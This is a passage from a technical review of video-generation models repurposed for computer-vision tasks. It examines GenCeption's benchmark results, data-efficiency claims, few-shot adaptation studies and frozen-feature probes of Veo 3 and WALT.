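Trained alone, GenCeption's keypoint model has a mean error of 71.8 millimetres on EMDB, about 1% lower than GVHMR's 72.6. GENMO's error is 73.0 and TRAM's is 74.4. GenCeption's more practical advantage is that it works from the full frame, without needing another system to detect the person or find the joints in 2D first.

Keypoint accuracy fell severely in joint training, and the generalist has no keypoint score. Using all of GenCeption's abilities therefore requires at least two 14-billion-parameter models, and getting its best score on every task requires more.

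Wang and colleagues suggest two causes for the failure: the unfamiliar coordinate output and the disruption from untrained tokens. Both are plausible but incomplete, because the keypoint specialist predicts the same coordinates through the same kind of tokens and works well. The failure must depend on something that happens when the tasks share a network. For example, the tasks might pull the weights in opposite directions, or keypoints might receive too small a share of the training.

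Two experiments could narrow this down. Drawing the joints as coloured dots in the output video would remove both the coordinates and the extra tokens. Stopping the video tokens from attending to the extra tokens would protect the pretrained attention while keeping the coordinates. Wang and colleagues report neither experiment, but they found that adding new attention layers for keypoints worked less well than adding tokens. They advise changing a pretrained network as little as possible, or redesigning the pretraining to allow more varied outputs.

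### Segmenting what a sentence describes

GenCeption's widest lead over the rivals that Wang and colleagues list is in referring segmentation, on the 2,006-video benchmark described in *MeViS* (2025). Most of the videos contain several similar objects, and the descriptions identify the target by its movement, as in "Giraffes turning around". People checking the annotations removed any description whose target they could easily pick out from a single frame.

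The second benchmark, Ref-DAVIS, depends much less on movement than MeViS does. A model that looked at one frame at a time scored 60.4 on Ref-DAVIS, about the same as a video model's 60.2. On MeViS, the same single-frame model scored 27.8, but 35.5 when it was given information from all the frames. A good MeViS score is therefore better evidence than a good Ref-DAVIS score that a model uses information across frames.

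GenCeption's specialist model scored 70.0 on MeViS, and its generalist model scored 69.0. Bagchi and colleagues had reached 60.3 by converting the same 14-billion-parameter Wan model in much the same way.

#### Whether GenCeption trained on MeViS

The GenCeption paper contradicts itself about whether the model was trained on data from the evaluation benchmarks. Wang and colleagues state that they trained it "without using any of the training sets provided alongside the evaluation benchmarks", but they also list MeViS among the datasets used to train referring segmentation. Most likely they trained on the 1,712 videos in the MeViS training split and tested on others. The MeViS score would then be legitimate, but it would not show zero-shot transfer, despite what the quoted statement implies. Ref-DAVIS is not listed as training data.

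Bagchi and colleagues also trained on MeViS, so training on it cannot explain GenCeption's lead over their model. Their model scored 57.6 with MeViS as its only source of masks and 60.3 after they added Ref-COCO and Ref-YouTube-VOS. GenCeption's training used nearly the same three sources.

A different set of test videos could explain GenCeption's lead of 9.7 points. *Deforming Videos to Masks* (2025) presents FlowRVS, which adapts the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan to this task. FlowRVS scored 51.1 on MeViS in the main comparison but 60.6, or 9.5 points higher, on "valid_u", a subset that its developers used to compare design choices. Wang and colleagues do not say which set they used. The small GenCeption scored 59.9, which is 0.7 points below FlowRVS's score on valid_u but 8.8 points above its score in the main comparison.

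Wang and colleagues say they followed the evaluation in *VoCap* (2025), which presents a 0.4-billion-parameter model for segmenting and captioning objects. VoCap's scores on MeViS came from the benchmark's official server, as did those of Bagchi and colleagues. GenCeption's scores probably did too, so its lead is probably real.

If it is, two teams obtained scores almost ten points apart from the same video generator and similar data. GenCeption uses frames with about 50% more pixels and reverses the sign of the network's output, a step that Bagchi and colleagues' published loss does not include. Nobody has isolated the cause of the gap. Training details evidently matter a great deal, so a difference of a few points between different backbones in different papers is weak evidence about which form of pretraining is better.

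#### Why SAM 3 is a weak baseline

The results also include Meta's SAM 3, which scored only 38.3 on MeViS. Meta built the model for short noun phrases, and *SAM 3* states that it is not designed for long descriptions. It detects objects in each frame separately and then links them over time. With a description such as "the first vehicle going to the left", the detector can find vehicles but cannot compare their movements.

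*AgentRVOS* (2026) shows how badly the format fits. When its developers gave SAM 3 the full descriptions, it returned an empty mask 38.9% of the time. They then built a system that divides the work:

1. A language model reduces the description to a short noun phrase.
2. SAM 3 tracks every matching object through the whole video.
3. A vision-language model looks at 16 frames with the candidates marked in different colours, and accepts, rejects or postpones each one.
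4. It repeats this for the undecided candidates, for up to three rounds, using only frames in which they appear.

This system needs no additional training, and with GPT-5 it scored 73.1 on MeViS, above GenCeption. The same general approach won a 2026 competition on the benchmark (*The 1st Winner for 5th PVUW MeViS-Text Challenge*, 2026).

| System | MeViS (J&F) | Ref-DAVIS (J&F) |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 alone | 38.3 | 41.3 |
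| SAM 3 with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5 | 64.5 |
| AgentRVOS: SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.7 | – |
| AgentRVOS: SAM 3 with GPT-5 | 73.1 | – |
| VoCap (0.4B) | 51.9 | 75.1 |
| Wan 14B, converted by Bagchi and colleagues | 60.3 | 75.0 |
| GenCeption, small specialist (1.3B) | 59.9 | 69.7 |
| GenCeption, large specialist (14B) | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| GenCeption, generalist (14B) | 69.0 | 75.8 |

GenCeption's result is still impressive for a network that runs once and has no separate language model to reason about the candidates. The systems listed in *MoVISA* (2026) that train a language model to direct a mask decoder score between 37 and 51 on MeViS. GenCeption's advantage on Ref-DAVIS is slight. Ref-DAVIS has only 30 videos under the VoCap protocol, and VoCap comes within 1.3 points of the large specialist with about one thirty-fifth of its parameters.

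GenCeption takes 81 frames per input, which cover 3.4 seconds at its normal frame rate. MeViS videos last 13 seconds on average, but the dataset supplies only about 68 frames per video, so a typical one fits into a single input if the frames are spaced further apart than normal. GenCeption's MeViS score is little evidence of how well it can follow an object for minutes.

### What "general-purpose" covers

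Wang and colleagues call video generators "general-purpose vision learners" in their title. They measured GenCeption on depth, surface normals, camera pose, foreground masks, referring segmentation and 3D keypoints. They also show examples of 2D keypoints and dense human pose but give no benchmark scores for either. They did not test whether GenCeption can classify images or actions, detect objects with boxes, count, read text, track objects through long videos or answer questions.

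In most of the tested tasks, the answer lines up with the input pixel by pixel. GenCeption's design suits such tasks well, because before any fine-tuning the network roughly copies its input. To produce a class label, a count or a sentence, it must condense a whole clip into a few symbols. Only GenCeption's extra tokens could return such an answer directly, and they are the part that failed in joint training. A developer could have the model draw a count as a numeral in the output video, but Wang and colleagues do not try this.

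GenCeption uses prompts in a more limited way than a language model does. For most tasks, the prompt only selects one of the output types the network was trained to produce. In referring segmentation, the network must interpret new sentences, but its output is always a mask. The experiments include no prompt for a kind of task absent from its training, so they do not test the flexibility that made GPT-3 notable.

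GenCeption is therefore general-purpose in the sense that one network can measure the geometry of a scene and find what a sentence describes, two jobs that VGGT-Ω and SAM 3 do separately. The term is too broad if it implies that the network can take over most of computer vision, since much of the field is recognition and question answering.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their results are strong evidence for a universal "world model" inside video generators. The Decoder's news article on GenCeption, *Google Deepmind argues video generators already contain the world models computer vision*, contrasts this claim with two opposing views. OpenWorldLib, a proposed definition of world models, excludes text-to-video models because they receive no feedback from the real world, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers generative video models a dead end. GenCeption's benchmarks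 cannot settle that dispute because they test the network only on frames it has already received, not on predicting what will happen next.

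## How much task data a video generator needs, and how far it generalises

GenCeption learned depth from about 8,080 labelled videos, while the strongest competing models used one to three million. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that the video generator already contained much of what a vision model needs. If they are right, a generator should be able to learn a new task from very few examples and handle scenes that those examples do not cover.

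### Learning from 30 examples or fewer

In *From Generation to Generalization*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) used at most 30 examples per task to adapt CogVideoX1.5, an open 5-billion-parameter generator that animates a starting image. They argued that if so little training is enough, the generator must already have the relevant knowledge.

Each example is a pair of images, such as a photograph and its mask. The researchers turned every pair into a nine-frame video that changes from the first image to the second. They froze the generator and trained a low-rank adapter to produce these videos from their first frame. To segment a new photograph, the adapted model generates a video starting from it, and the last frame is the predicted mask. Every task used the same text prompt, which did not describe any of them.

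| Number of examples | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenting dogs (mIoU) | 21.5 | 30.5 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| Human pose (match rate, %) | 39.2 | 44.8 | 55.5 | 65.6 |

The match rate measures how often the model puts a head, torso, arm or leg in roughly the right place. It does not penalise surplus body parts, so it is lenient. The segmentation scores would be poor for a finished system, but they were still rising at 30 examples. Training on 30 examples took about three hours on one consumer graphics card. Results from three examples are unstable. The same generator scored 21.5 on dogs in one set of runs and 34.1 in a second.

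After training on a few pictures of dogs, the model sometimes wrongly segmented every animal, or whatever object was in the centre. The pictures fit these rules as well as they fit the rule "segment dogs", so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about which things belong together.

Depth estimation was less successful. The depth maps looked reasonable, but Acuaviva and colleagues found that they did not give good estimates, because the adapted model tended to shift colours slightly and the colours encode distance. The shifts were similar on training and test images, so a fixed correction might remove them.

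The video model was also tested on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. With a separate adapter and two attempts for each puzzle, it solved 16.75% of the public evaluation set. Prompted language models from 2024 ranged from 8% (Gemini 1.5) to 21% (o1-preview). The comparison gives the video model an advantage, because it trained on each puzzle's examples and did not have to give the size of the answer grid separately. The result is still surprising for a network that had not trained on such puzzles beforehand.

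These experiments had no control, because Acuaviva and colleagues did not give the same examples to an image generator or a self-supervised model such as DINO. They showed that a video generator can adapt quickly, but other pretrained models might adapt just as quickly.

### Visual sentences

GPT-3 could pick up a task from demonstrations in its prompt. *UniVid* (Chen, Gu and Mao, 2025) tries a similar format with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan. It arranges the data as "visual sentences" with four parts: an example input, its output, a new input and the output to be predicted. One sentence might be a photograph, its depth map, a second photograph and its depth map. Each part is either a single image or a 17-frame clip. During training, only the last part contains noise, and the other three serve as context.

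The generator needed some training to use this format, so Chen, Gu and Mao trained low-rank adapters with 20 examples for each of six tasks. The same data can teach the reverse task. If the depth map comes before the photograph, the model learns to generate a scene from its depth.

For the benchmark tests, UniVid was trained on small subsets of the usual training data, such as 65 images from NYUv2. It was compared with the Large Vision Model (LVM), a 7-billion-parameter network pretrained on sequences of images and annotations.

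| Test | UniVid | LVM |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, BIPED (F-score, higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.656 |
| Semantic segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Depth, NYUv2 (AbsRel) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Surface normals, NYUv2 (mean error) | 29.8° | 30.8° |

UniVid beat LVM in every comparison, but LVM is a weak baseline. For comparison, Vision Banana's errors on NYUv2 were 0.081 for depth and 17.8° for normals. Only UniVid's edge maps are good in absolute terms. Edges are already visible in the photograph, but semantic segmentation requires a consistent colour for every class. Chen, Gu and Mao acknowledge that their model cannot guarantee this consistency.

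UniVid also did not learn from its context in the way GPT-3 did. When its developers trained it with one demonstration per sentence and tested it with three, its depth error rose from 61.0 to 86.6 (in pixel values). Versions trained with two or three demonstrations also did best when given only one. The model probably learned each task during training and used the demonstration mainly to recognise which task to do.

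Joint training worked better here than it did for GenCeption. One adapter trained on all six tasks outperformed separate adapters on every task. With so few examples per task, the benefit of sharing data may outweigh any conflict between tasks.

### Where "7 to 500 times less data" comes from

To estimate depth accurately, GenCeption used far more than 20 examples, but far fewer than its rivals did. Wang and colleagues state that it performs comparably to leading models such as D4RT and VGGT-Ω with 7 to 500 times less training data. The table shows the amounts they list for each model, though several of the rivals' figures are approximate.

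| Model | Datasets | Videos | Frames | Frames relative to GenCeption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCeption (depth) | 4 | 8,080 | 1.23 million | 1 |
| D4RT | 11 or more | 1 million | 86 million | 70 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 22 or more | 1.23 million | 200 million | 163 |
| VGGT-Ω | 33 or more | 3 million | 600 million | 488 |

The upper figure of 500 matches VGGT-Ω's frame count, but nothing in the table gives a ratio of 7. Counting videos instead of frames gives ratios from 124 to 371, and counting datasets gives ratios from about 3 to 8, with none equal to 7. The 7 is most likely missing a zero, since D4RT used 70 times as many frames. Otherwise, it would have to refer to a model trained on about 9 million frames, and the table has no such model.

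A ratio of 70 to 490 is impressive, but it does not mean that the rival models needed all their data. *VGGT-Ω* describes deliberately scaling up training, with 15 times more supervised data than earlier work. Wang and colleagues did not train VGGT-Ω or D4RT on GenCeption's 1.23 million frames, so this comparison does not show how much accuracy those models would lose with that little data. The rivals' data also taught a single network to estimate both depth and camera position, while GenCeption's best depth scores come from a model that only estimates depth.

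### The data that the count leaves out

The 1.23 million frames are only the labelled depth data. *Wan* reports that its model was pretrained on billions of images and videos, or on the order of a trillion tokens. At GenCeption's resolution, 1.23 million frames come to about half a billion tokens, roughly one two-thousandth of that.

Wan's developers collected this material from internal copyrighted sources and publicly accessible data. They discarded about half of it with automatic filters for problems such as blur, overexposure and too much on-screen text. They then sorted the rest into 100 clusters and selected from each to keep rare subjects. They excluded shaky footage and crowded street scenes, and reduced the share of videos in which only the camera moves. For the final stage, they chose millions of high-quality clips from 12 categories, including animals, humans and vehicles.

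The larger Wan model also began its training on still images, and its developers kept images in the training data after adding video. Some of what the model learned about shapes and objects may therefore come from still images, which makes it harder to attribute GenCeption's results to video alone.

The count also excludes pretraining data for the competing models, which start from DINO or VideoMAE models trained on unlabelled images or video. The comparison is therefore consistent, but counting all the data would shrink GenCeption's advantage and might reverse it. The labelled-data count is still useful to a developer who can download Wan for free and needs to pay only for labels.

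Such ratios also depend heavily on how researchers count their rivals' data. *DVD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the small Wan model to depth with 367,000 synthetic frames and reported using 163 times less task data than leading models. That figure is based on a count of 60 million frames for a rival, Video Depth Anything. *ICDepth* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists the same rival at 1.35 million frames, which would reduce the ratio to less than 4. Video Depth Anything builds on an image model, Depth Anything V2, which *ICDepth* lists at 62.6 million. The smaller count presumably leaves out the image model's training data.

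### Three teams with the same generator

The evidence for data efficiency is stronger than the evidence for the ratios. Three teams independently adapted the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model to depth estimation with about a million synthetic frames or fewer, and reached similar accuracy on KITTI, a dataset of real driving scenes.

| Model | Labelled frames | KITTI AbsRel | KITTI delta-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
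| GenCeption, small version | 1.23 million | 0.060 | 97.3% |
| ICDepth | 0.8 million | 0.061 | 96.8% |
| DVD | 0.37 million | 0.067 | 96.7% |

ICDepth and DVD both beat Video Depth Anything on KITTI in their own evaluations, though the scoring methods may differ slightly and all three training sets included Virtual KITTI, which imitates KITTI's streets. On the animated film Sintel, ICDepth also beat Video Depth Anything, but DVD had a higher average error (0.445 against 0.397).

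Achieving low error with little data still depends on how researchers adapt the generator. Zhang and colleagues found that DVD's error on KITTI was 0.067 with the timestep fixed at 0.5 but 0.138 with it fixed at 0. GenCeption did well with the timestep at 0, perhaps because full training can change how a generator responds to the timestep more thoroughly than the low-rank adapter that DVD uses.

He, Xie and colleagues also found that Wan's features alone were not enough for precise depth in their design, so they added features from DINOv2 and information about the video's resolution. Without these additions, the error on Sintel rose from 0.250 to 0.306. ICDepth's efficiency therefore comes partly from a second pretrained model. GenCeption doesn't use one, so the need for extra features may be specific to ICDepth's method, which still generates depth from noise over several steps.

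### Variety and model size

Wang and colleagues trained depth models on two sets of labelled data. The smaller set contained only their 7,500 rendered videos of people, and the larger one added about 580 videos from the three public synthetic datasets. The table shows the depth error (AbsRel) for both sizes of GenCeption, with Depth Anything 3 for comparison.

| Model | Labelled data | Sintel | KITTI | ETH3D | Average |
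|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCeption 1.3B | Rendered people | 0.201 | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.122 |
| GenCeption 1.3B | With three more datasets | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| GenCeption 14B | Rendered people | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.093 |
| GenCeption 14B | With three more datasets | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Depth Anything 3 (1.15B) | 22 or more datasets | 0.201 | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.096 |

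The extra datasets increased the number of videos by 8% but reduced the average error by about 23% for both models. The added videos are longer, so the number of frames grew by 37%, from 0.9 to 1.23 million. The improvement more plausibly came from new kinds of scene than from the extra frames. A third more of the same material would be unlikely to help this much, especially as training already repeated each video many times. Wang and colleagues do not report a run with 580 more videos of rendered people, which would have tested this directly.

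Some of the gain comes from training on data that resembles the test data. The small model improved most on KITTI, where its error fell by 39% once the training data included Virtual KITTI. This resemblance cannot explain all of the gain, because the large model improved most on Sintel, by 28%.

Increasing the model size had about the same effect as adding the extra data. The large model trained only on rendered people had almost the same average error as the small model trained on all four datasets (0.093 against 0.094). Size helped most on real footage. When both models were trained only on rendered people, the large model's error was 39% lower than the small model's on KITTI and 43% lower on ETH3D, but only 10% lower on Sintel.

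### From rendered people to real streets

The large model's score of 0.060 on KITTI is the best measured evidence that GenCeption generalises. The model trained on computer-generated videos of one person at a time, yet it estimated depth in real traffic about as accurately as Depth Anything 3, which trained on roughly 200 million frames. GenCeption's estimates were within 25% of the true depth for 97.1% of pixels.

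Some of the rendered people appeared in full 3D scenes, where the depth labels could also cover floors, walls and other objects. "Trained only on people" is therefore an incomplete description, because the model also had some examples of how depth varies across a whole scene. Wang and colleagues do not report how many videos used full scenes or how many of these showed streets.

The small model had the same labels but did much worse on KITTI, with an error of 0.099 and only 89.2% of pixels within the limit. The backgrounds were therefore not enough by themselves to produce the large model's result. The difference must come from the generator, either because the larger version learned more about real scenes in pretraining or because its size helps it apply the labels more widely.

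GenCeption's specialist model for surface normals provides a second measurement of generalisation. It trained only on the rendered people, because the three added datasets supplied only depth and camera data. It still narrowly beat the best rival on Sintel, where every model makes large errors. Sintel contains human characters, so this transfer is less demanding than the one from people to traffic.

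He, Xie and colleagues also tested generalisation to low light by darkening Sintel videos and adding sensor noise. Their depth training data contained no such videos. ICDepth's delta-1 score fell by 4.0%, compared with 8.4% for DepthCrafter and 13.2% for Depth Anything V2. But the score of Depth Any Video, which also starts from a video generator, fell by 13.2% too, so starting from a video generator does not guarantee robustness. ICDepth's smaller drop may be partly due to its newer generator or its other components.

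### Animals, robots and groups of people

Wang and colleagues claim broader generalisation, which they call emergent behaviour. In their example images, GenCeption produces depth, normals, masks and skeletons for a dog, a tiger and a hippopotamus. It also works on humanoid robots and on videos with several people, although each training video contained only one person. Some outputs show finer detail than the training data, such as a cat's whiskers.

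The researchers selected these example images and gave no scores or count of failures. The images are good evidence that such transfer is possible, but they don't show how often it succeeds or how accurate it is. Wan's decoder is designed to reproduce fine detail, so a whisker can look sharp in a depth map and still be at the wrong depth.

One benchmark offers partial evidence that GenCeption works on groups of people. Its specialist for surface normals beat Sapiens on Hi4D, which shows pairs of people in close contact, so it can recover the surfaces of two people who touch or overlap. The test does not require it to tell them apart, which it would need to do to give each person a separate mask or skeleton.

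The animals are also less novel than they appear. GenCeption's labelled videos contained no tigers, but Wan's developers chose animals as one of the categories for the final stage of its training. They also trained their captioning model on several million images of specific kinds of animals, plants and vehicles so that captions would name them correctly. GenCeption had to produce a new type of output for familiar subjects, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar one.

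Whether such an extension counts as a success depends on the task. When Acuaviva and colleagues trained a model on dogs and it segmented other animals, they listed this as a failure. A model trained on people that segments a tiger has done much the same thing, which is useful if the user wants the main subject of the video but wrong if they want only people. Depth and surface normals avoid this ambiguity because they have one correct answer for every object.

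### A small specialist trained on synthetic people

GenCeption had to generalise from rendered images to real ones, and from people to other subjects. The first does not require a video generator. In *DAViD*, Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025) trained compact models entirely on synthetic images of people and applied them to real photographs. Their training set contained about 300,000 images, according to a summary on the website Paper Notes.

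DAViD matches the much larger GenCeption specialist on PhotoMatte and has a slightly higher depth error on Goliath, a dataset of people. The gap is wider for surface normals on Hi4D, where DAViD's error is 15.4° and GenCeption's is 11.0°. Saleh and colleagues attribute DAViD's accuracy to the fine detail and perfect labels of its synthetic training data.

Much of GenCeption's success on real footage of people may therefore come from good rendering. But DAViD's results cannot explain the results on KITTI, because DAViD is a model for people and has no score on street scenes. The video generator seems to make a greater difference to the second gap.

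### Existing knowledge or easy labels

Fine-tuning can work with few labels. This may be because it reveals knowledge the generator already had, or because dense geometry may be easy to learn from exact synthetic labels for any network that starts with reasonably good features.

DAViD supports the view that much of the performance comes from the labels. So does the fact that other pretrained video networks learned depth from the same 7,500 videos, though less accurately than Wan. The usual depth tests also make the task easier because they score only relative distances.

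Easy labels alone do not explain these results. Training Wan's transformer on them from random weights failed, and the larger generator had a much lower error on KITTI than the smaller one when trained on the same labels. The generator also influenced the model that segmented all animals after being trained only on dogs, since nothing in its examples marked out animals as a group.

A video generator has to learn more than an output format to predict depth accurately. Acuaviva and colleagues got inaccurate depth maps from a few examples, and UniVid's depth error was 0.27 after training on 65 images. Segmentation improved quickly with 10 or 30 examples, whereas the accurate depth models used hundreds of thousands of frames. Most plausibly, pretraining supplies features that separate objects and indicate their layout, and the depth labels teach the network to turn those features into precise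 distances.

Wang and colleagues' results cannot show how much each part contributes, because they tested only two amounts of labelled data, 7,500 and 8,080 videos, and the larger set also added new kinds of scene. A clearer experiment would train Wan, DINOv3 and an image generator on 100, 1,000 and 7,500 of the same rendered videos. If Wan's advantage were greatest with 100 videos and almost gone with 7,500, its pretraining would mainly be reducing the number of labelled videos needed. If the advantage remained at 7,500, the generator would be contributing something that models do not learn from these labels.

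## What the frozen features of video generators contain

GenCeption's ability to estimate depth comes partly from pretraining on video generation and partly from fine-tuning on labelled examples. The two contributions are hard to tell apart after fine-tuning, which can change any weight in the transformer. Training a small readout on the frozen network separates them, because the readout can only select and combine information that the activations already contain.

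This makes the frozen test stricter than fine-tuning, but a failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the information may be present in a form that the readout cannot extract. The simplest readout averages the activations over the whole video and applies one linear layer, so it loses track of where and when things happened. An attentive readout learns which positions to use. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), the paper on the original V-JEPA, gives the basic formula:

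output = Σ_i w_i W_v s_i, where w_i = exp(q · W_k s_i) / Σ_j exp(q · W_k s_j)

Here s_i is the activation at position i, and the readout learns the query q and the matrices W_k and W_v. Positions that match the query get larger weights. To recognise pouring, for example, the readout can give most of the weight to the mouth of a jug and almost none to the kitchen behind it. A linear layer then converts the output into a score for each class.

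### One generator trained on images and on video

*From Image to Video* (Vélez, Polanía et al., 2025) uses frozen features to isolate the value of training on video. It compares two 284-million-parameter versions of WALT, a text-to-video diffusion transformer whose design also works for still images. V-WALT learned to generate video, while I-WALT learned to generate images from the same data, with single frames replacing the clips.

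The researchers added a little noise to the latent of each 17-frame clip, ran the network once without a caption, and trained readouts on the activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. They tested other pretrained models the same way. The table shows some of the results, including those for a V-WALT with 1.9 billion parameters.

| Test | I-WALT | V-WALT | V-WALT, 1.9B | Best other model |
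|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs, ImageNet (accuracy) | 60.7% | 61.8% | 72.8% | 85.4%, DINOv2 |
| Actions recognisable from appearance, Kinetics-400 (accuracy) | 52.7% | 55.2% | 61.5% | 76.0%, SigLIP |
| Actions defined by movement, Something-Something V2 (accuracy) | 36.0% | 51.0% | 59.7% | 68.4%, V-JEPA |
| Depth, ScanNet (AbsRel, lower is better) | 0.199 | 0.185 | 0.124 | 0.108, DINOv2 |
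| Camera pose, RealEstate10K (error, lower is better) | 2.095 | 0.826 | 0.617 | 0.409, V-JEPA |
| Point tracking, Perception Test (higher is better) | 0.449 | 0.756 | 0.735 | 0.737, V-JEPA |

Training on video greatly improved camera pose estimation, point tracking and the recognition of movements, but hardly affected the recognition of objects in photographs. This comparison is close to the controlled one that the Vision Banana experiments lacked, but part of the gain comes from how the models process a clip. V-WALT combines information across frames before passing features to the readout, whereas I-WALT processes each frame separately.

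Vélez and colleagues showed this difference with a video of a brick wall, making versions in which only one region moved and the rest was frozen. The first frame was identical in every version, but V-WALT's features for that frame highlighted whichever region was about to move, while I-WALT's features stayed the same.

Vélez and colleagues concluded that video diffusion models compete with other video models on depth and motion but have a "core weakness" on semantic tasks, which require recognizing what things are. The table supports the claim about semantic tasks more strongly than the claim about depth and motion. The large V-WALT trailed the best models by 12 to 15 points on ImageNet and Kinetics. On geometric tasks it was competitive but rarely the best, and V-JEPA had a third less error on camera pose with less than a third of the parameters.

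However, the larger V-WALT scored 11 points higher on ImageNet than the smaller one, so a much stronger generator might catch up.

### How Gen4U reads Veo 3

King and colleagues tested this with Veo 3 and revised the earlier conclusion. Their team includes Vélez, who had helped reach that conclusion.

Gen4U compresses a video into its latent, adds a chosen amount of noise and runs Veo 3's transformer once. It keeps the activations at one layer as the features and discards Veo 3's prediction of the noise. The transformer also takes a caption, which is always a generic phrase such as "A video of a scene" and so cannot reveal the answer. An empty caption worked about equally well. The random seed is fixed, so the same video always produces the same features.

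Adding noise to a perception system's input can be useful because the network then has to infer the scene from a damaged version of it. Features that represent objects and their movements help with that.

Training a readout for every layer and noise level would take a lot of computation, so King and colleagues began with a measure that needs no training.

### Comparing neighbours

Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment measures whether two networks consider the same items similar. Given N videos with captions, the video generator turns each video into one list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. The two lists can have different lengths, since the method never compares them directly. It finds the k nearest neighbours of every item within each network's own space and measures the overlap:

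alignment = (1/N) Σ_i |X_k(i) ∩ Y_k(i)| / k

X_k(i) is the set of the k videos closest to video i by the generator's features, and Y_k(i) is the set of the k closest by caption. The following example uses four videos and k = 1.

| Video | Nearest by the generator's features | Nearest by caption | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog swims | A child swims | A dog sleeps | No |
| A child swims | A dog swims | A dog swims | Yes |
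| A dog sleeps | A cat sleeps | A cat sleeps | Yes |
| A cat sleeps | A dog sleeps | A dog sleeps | Yes |

Three of the four match, so the alignment is 0.75. Random neighbours would give 1/3 on average, because each video has only three possible neighbours. King and colleagues used 1,024 videos and k = 10, so chance alignment is about 0.01 (10/1,023), and a score that looks low can be far above chance.

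In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) had applied this measure to 85 vision models and variants. With one caption per video, the image model DINOv2 reached about 0.22 when they averaged its features over several frames. VideoMAEv2, which learned from video without any text, scored highest. Using more frames and captions raised the best scores to nearly 0.4 without changing the models. Zhu and colleagues described the alignment of generative models as "quite weak".

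In King and colleagues' experiments, the newer generators, Wan 2.2 and Veo 3, both did better than WALT, and Veo 3 did best. Veo 3's features also aligned well with those of DINOv2 and VideoMAEv2. King and colleagues infer that better generators have richer features. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because it comes from three generators that differ in size, data and design. More training also did not improve WALT's features for every task. They kept getting better for recognition, but got worse for camera pose after about a quarter of the training.

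Alignment is only an indirect measure of usefulness. In self-supervised video models, Zhu and colleagues found that it correlated with accuracy on action recognition, depth, camera pose and box tracking, but only weakly with point tracking. They did not measure these correlations in generators. Alignment is also limited by the language models' caption features, which can miss the order of events. In a test with coloured shapes, these features usually placed "A appears after B" closest to "B appears after A". A high alignment score therefore mainly shows that a model groups videos by what they contain.

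### The best layer and noise level

For both Veo 3 and Wan 2.2, alignment with captions was highest at a noise level of about 60%, measured as a fraction of the noise steps. Wan 2.2's alignment peaked about a quarter of the way through the network, but Veo 3's had two peaks with a dip between them, a pattern for which King and colleagues do not have a firm explanation. Anyone applying the method to a new model therefore has to search for the best layer again.

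Trained readouts for action recognition narrowed down the depth and noise level at which Veo 3's features work best. The linear readout did best at about 70% depth and 60% noise, and the attentive readout at about 80% depth and 30% noise. King and colleagues propose that less noise preserves more detail, but that this detail is spread over many positions, so averaging blurs it while attention can pick out the positions that matter.

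The attentive readout also has about six times as many parameters, which could be a simpler explanation for its advantage. King and colleagues reject this explanation because the advantage nearly disappeared at 90% noise in the early and middle layers, where the extra parameters should still have helped if they caused the advantage. This shows that the attentive readout depends on information in the features, though its size may still contribute when that information is available.

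Accuracy fell sharply in the last layers, where the network has to produce its noise prediction and apparently discards the more abstract information. GenCeption takes its answer from the end of the network and feeds in a clean latent. Gen4U's results suggest both choices are poor, but fine-tuning can change what the last layers produce, so the best settings for a frozen network may not be the best for a fine-tuned one.

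Features from a single layer and noise level also miss some of the information in Veo 3. In a smaller experiment with 100 training clips per action, a linear classifier reached 17.0% with the best single combination and 21.9% with a weighted sum of features from 12 layers and 4 noise levels. A cross-attention module that combined the same features reached 24.9%. Using four noise levels requires four passes through the network instead of one.

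### Action recognition and the missing competitors

The main test of Veo 3's features was Something-Something V2, the dataset of actions that differ in how a movement unfolds. King and colleagues compared Gen4U with models that used a similar one-block attentive readout. Gen4U scored 71.3%, or 72.6% when they hid some frames' features during training and took other standard steps against overfitting. The best other model in their table was the original V-JEPA, at 72.2%.

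The 0.4-point difference amounts to about 100 of the 24,777 validation clips, so the two models perform almost equally well. King and colleagues call the result the state of the art in this setup, but their table omits V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1, both of which they cite. The next table adds those models.

| Model | Parameters | Attentive readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-WALT | 1.9B | One block | 59.7% |
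| 4DS, a masked autoencoder | 21.5B | One block | 68.2% |
| V-JEPA | 0.6B | One block | 72.2% |
| Veo 3, read by Gen4U | Undisclosed | One block | 72.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1B | One block, 16 frames at 256 pixels | 74.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1B | Four blocks, 64 frames at 384 pixels | 77.3% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2B | Four blocks | 77.7% |

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports both results for that model. The 74.8% comes from the protocol closest to Gen4U's and is about two points higher than Gen4U's score. However, the V-JEPA 2 evaluation averages predictions over six views of each clip, which usually helps, and King and colleagues do not describe doing the same. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.7%, but with a larger readout, so that result is not directly comparable with Gen4U's. Even with these differences, Veo 3 does not lead on this test.

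The evaluation protocol has a large effect on these scores. With frozen weights each time, the original V-JEPA scored 68.4% in Vélez and colleagues' evaluation, 72.2% in King and colleagues' table and 74.3% in *V-JEPA 2*. V-WALT's score is 59.7% in both of the first two. Some of the 13-point gap between V-WALT and Veo 3 may therefore come from differences in evaluation rather than a better generator.

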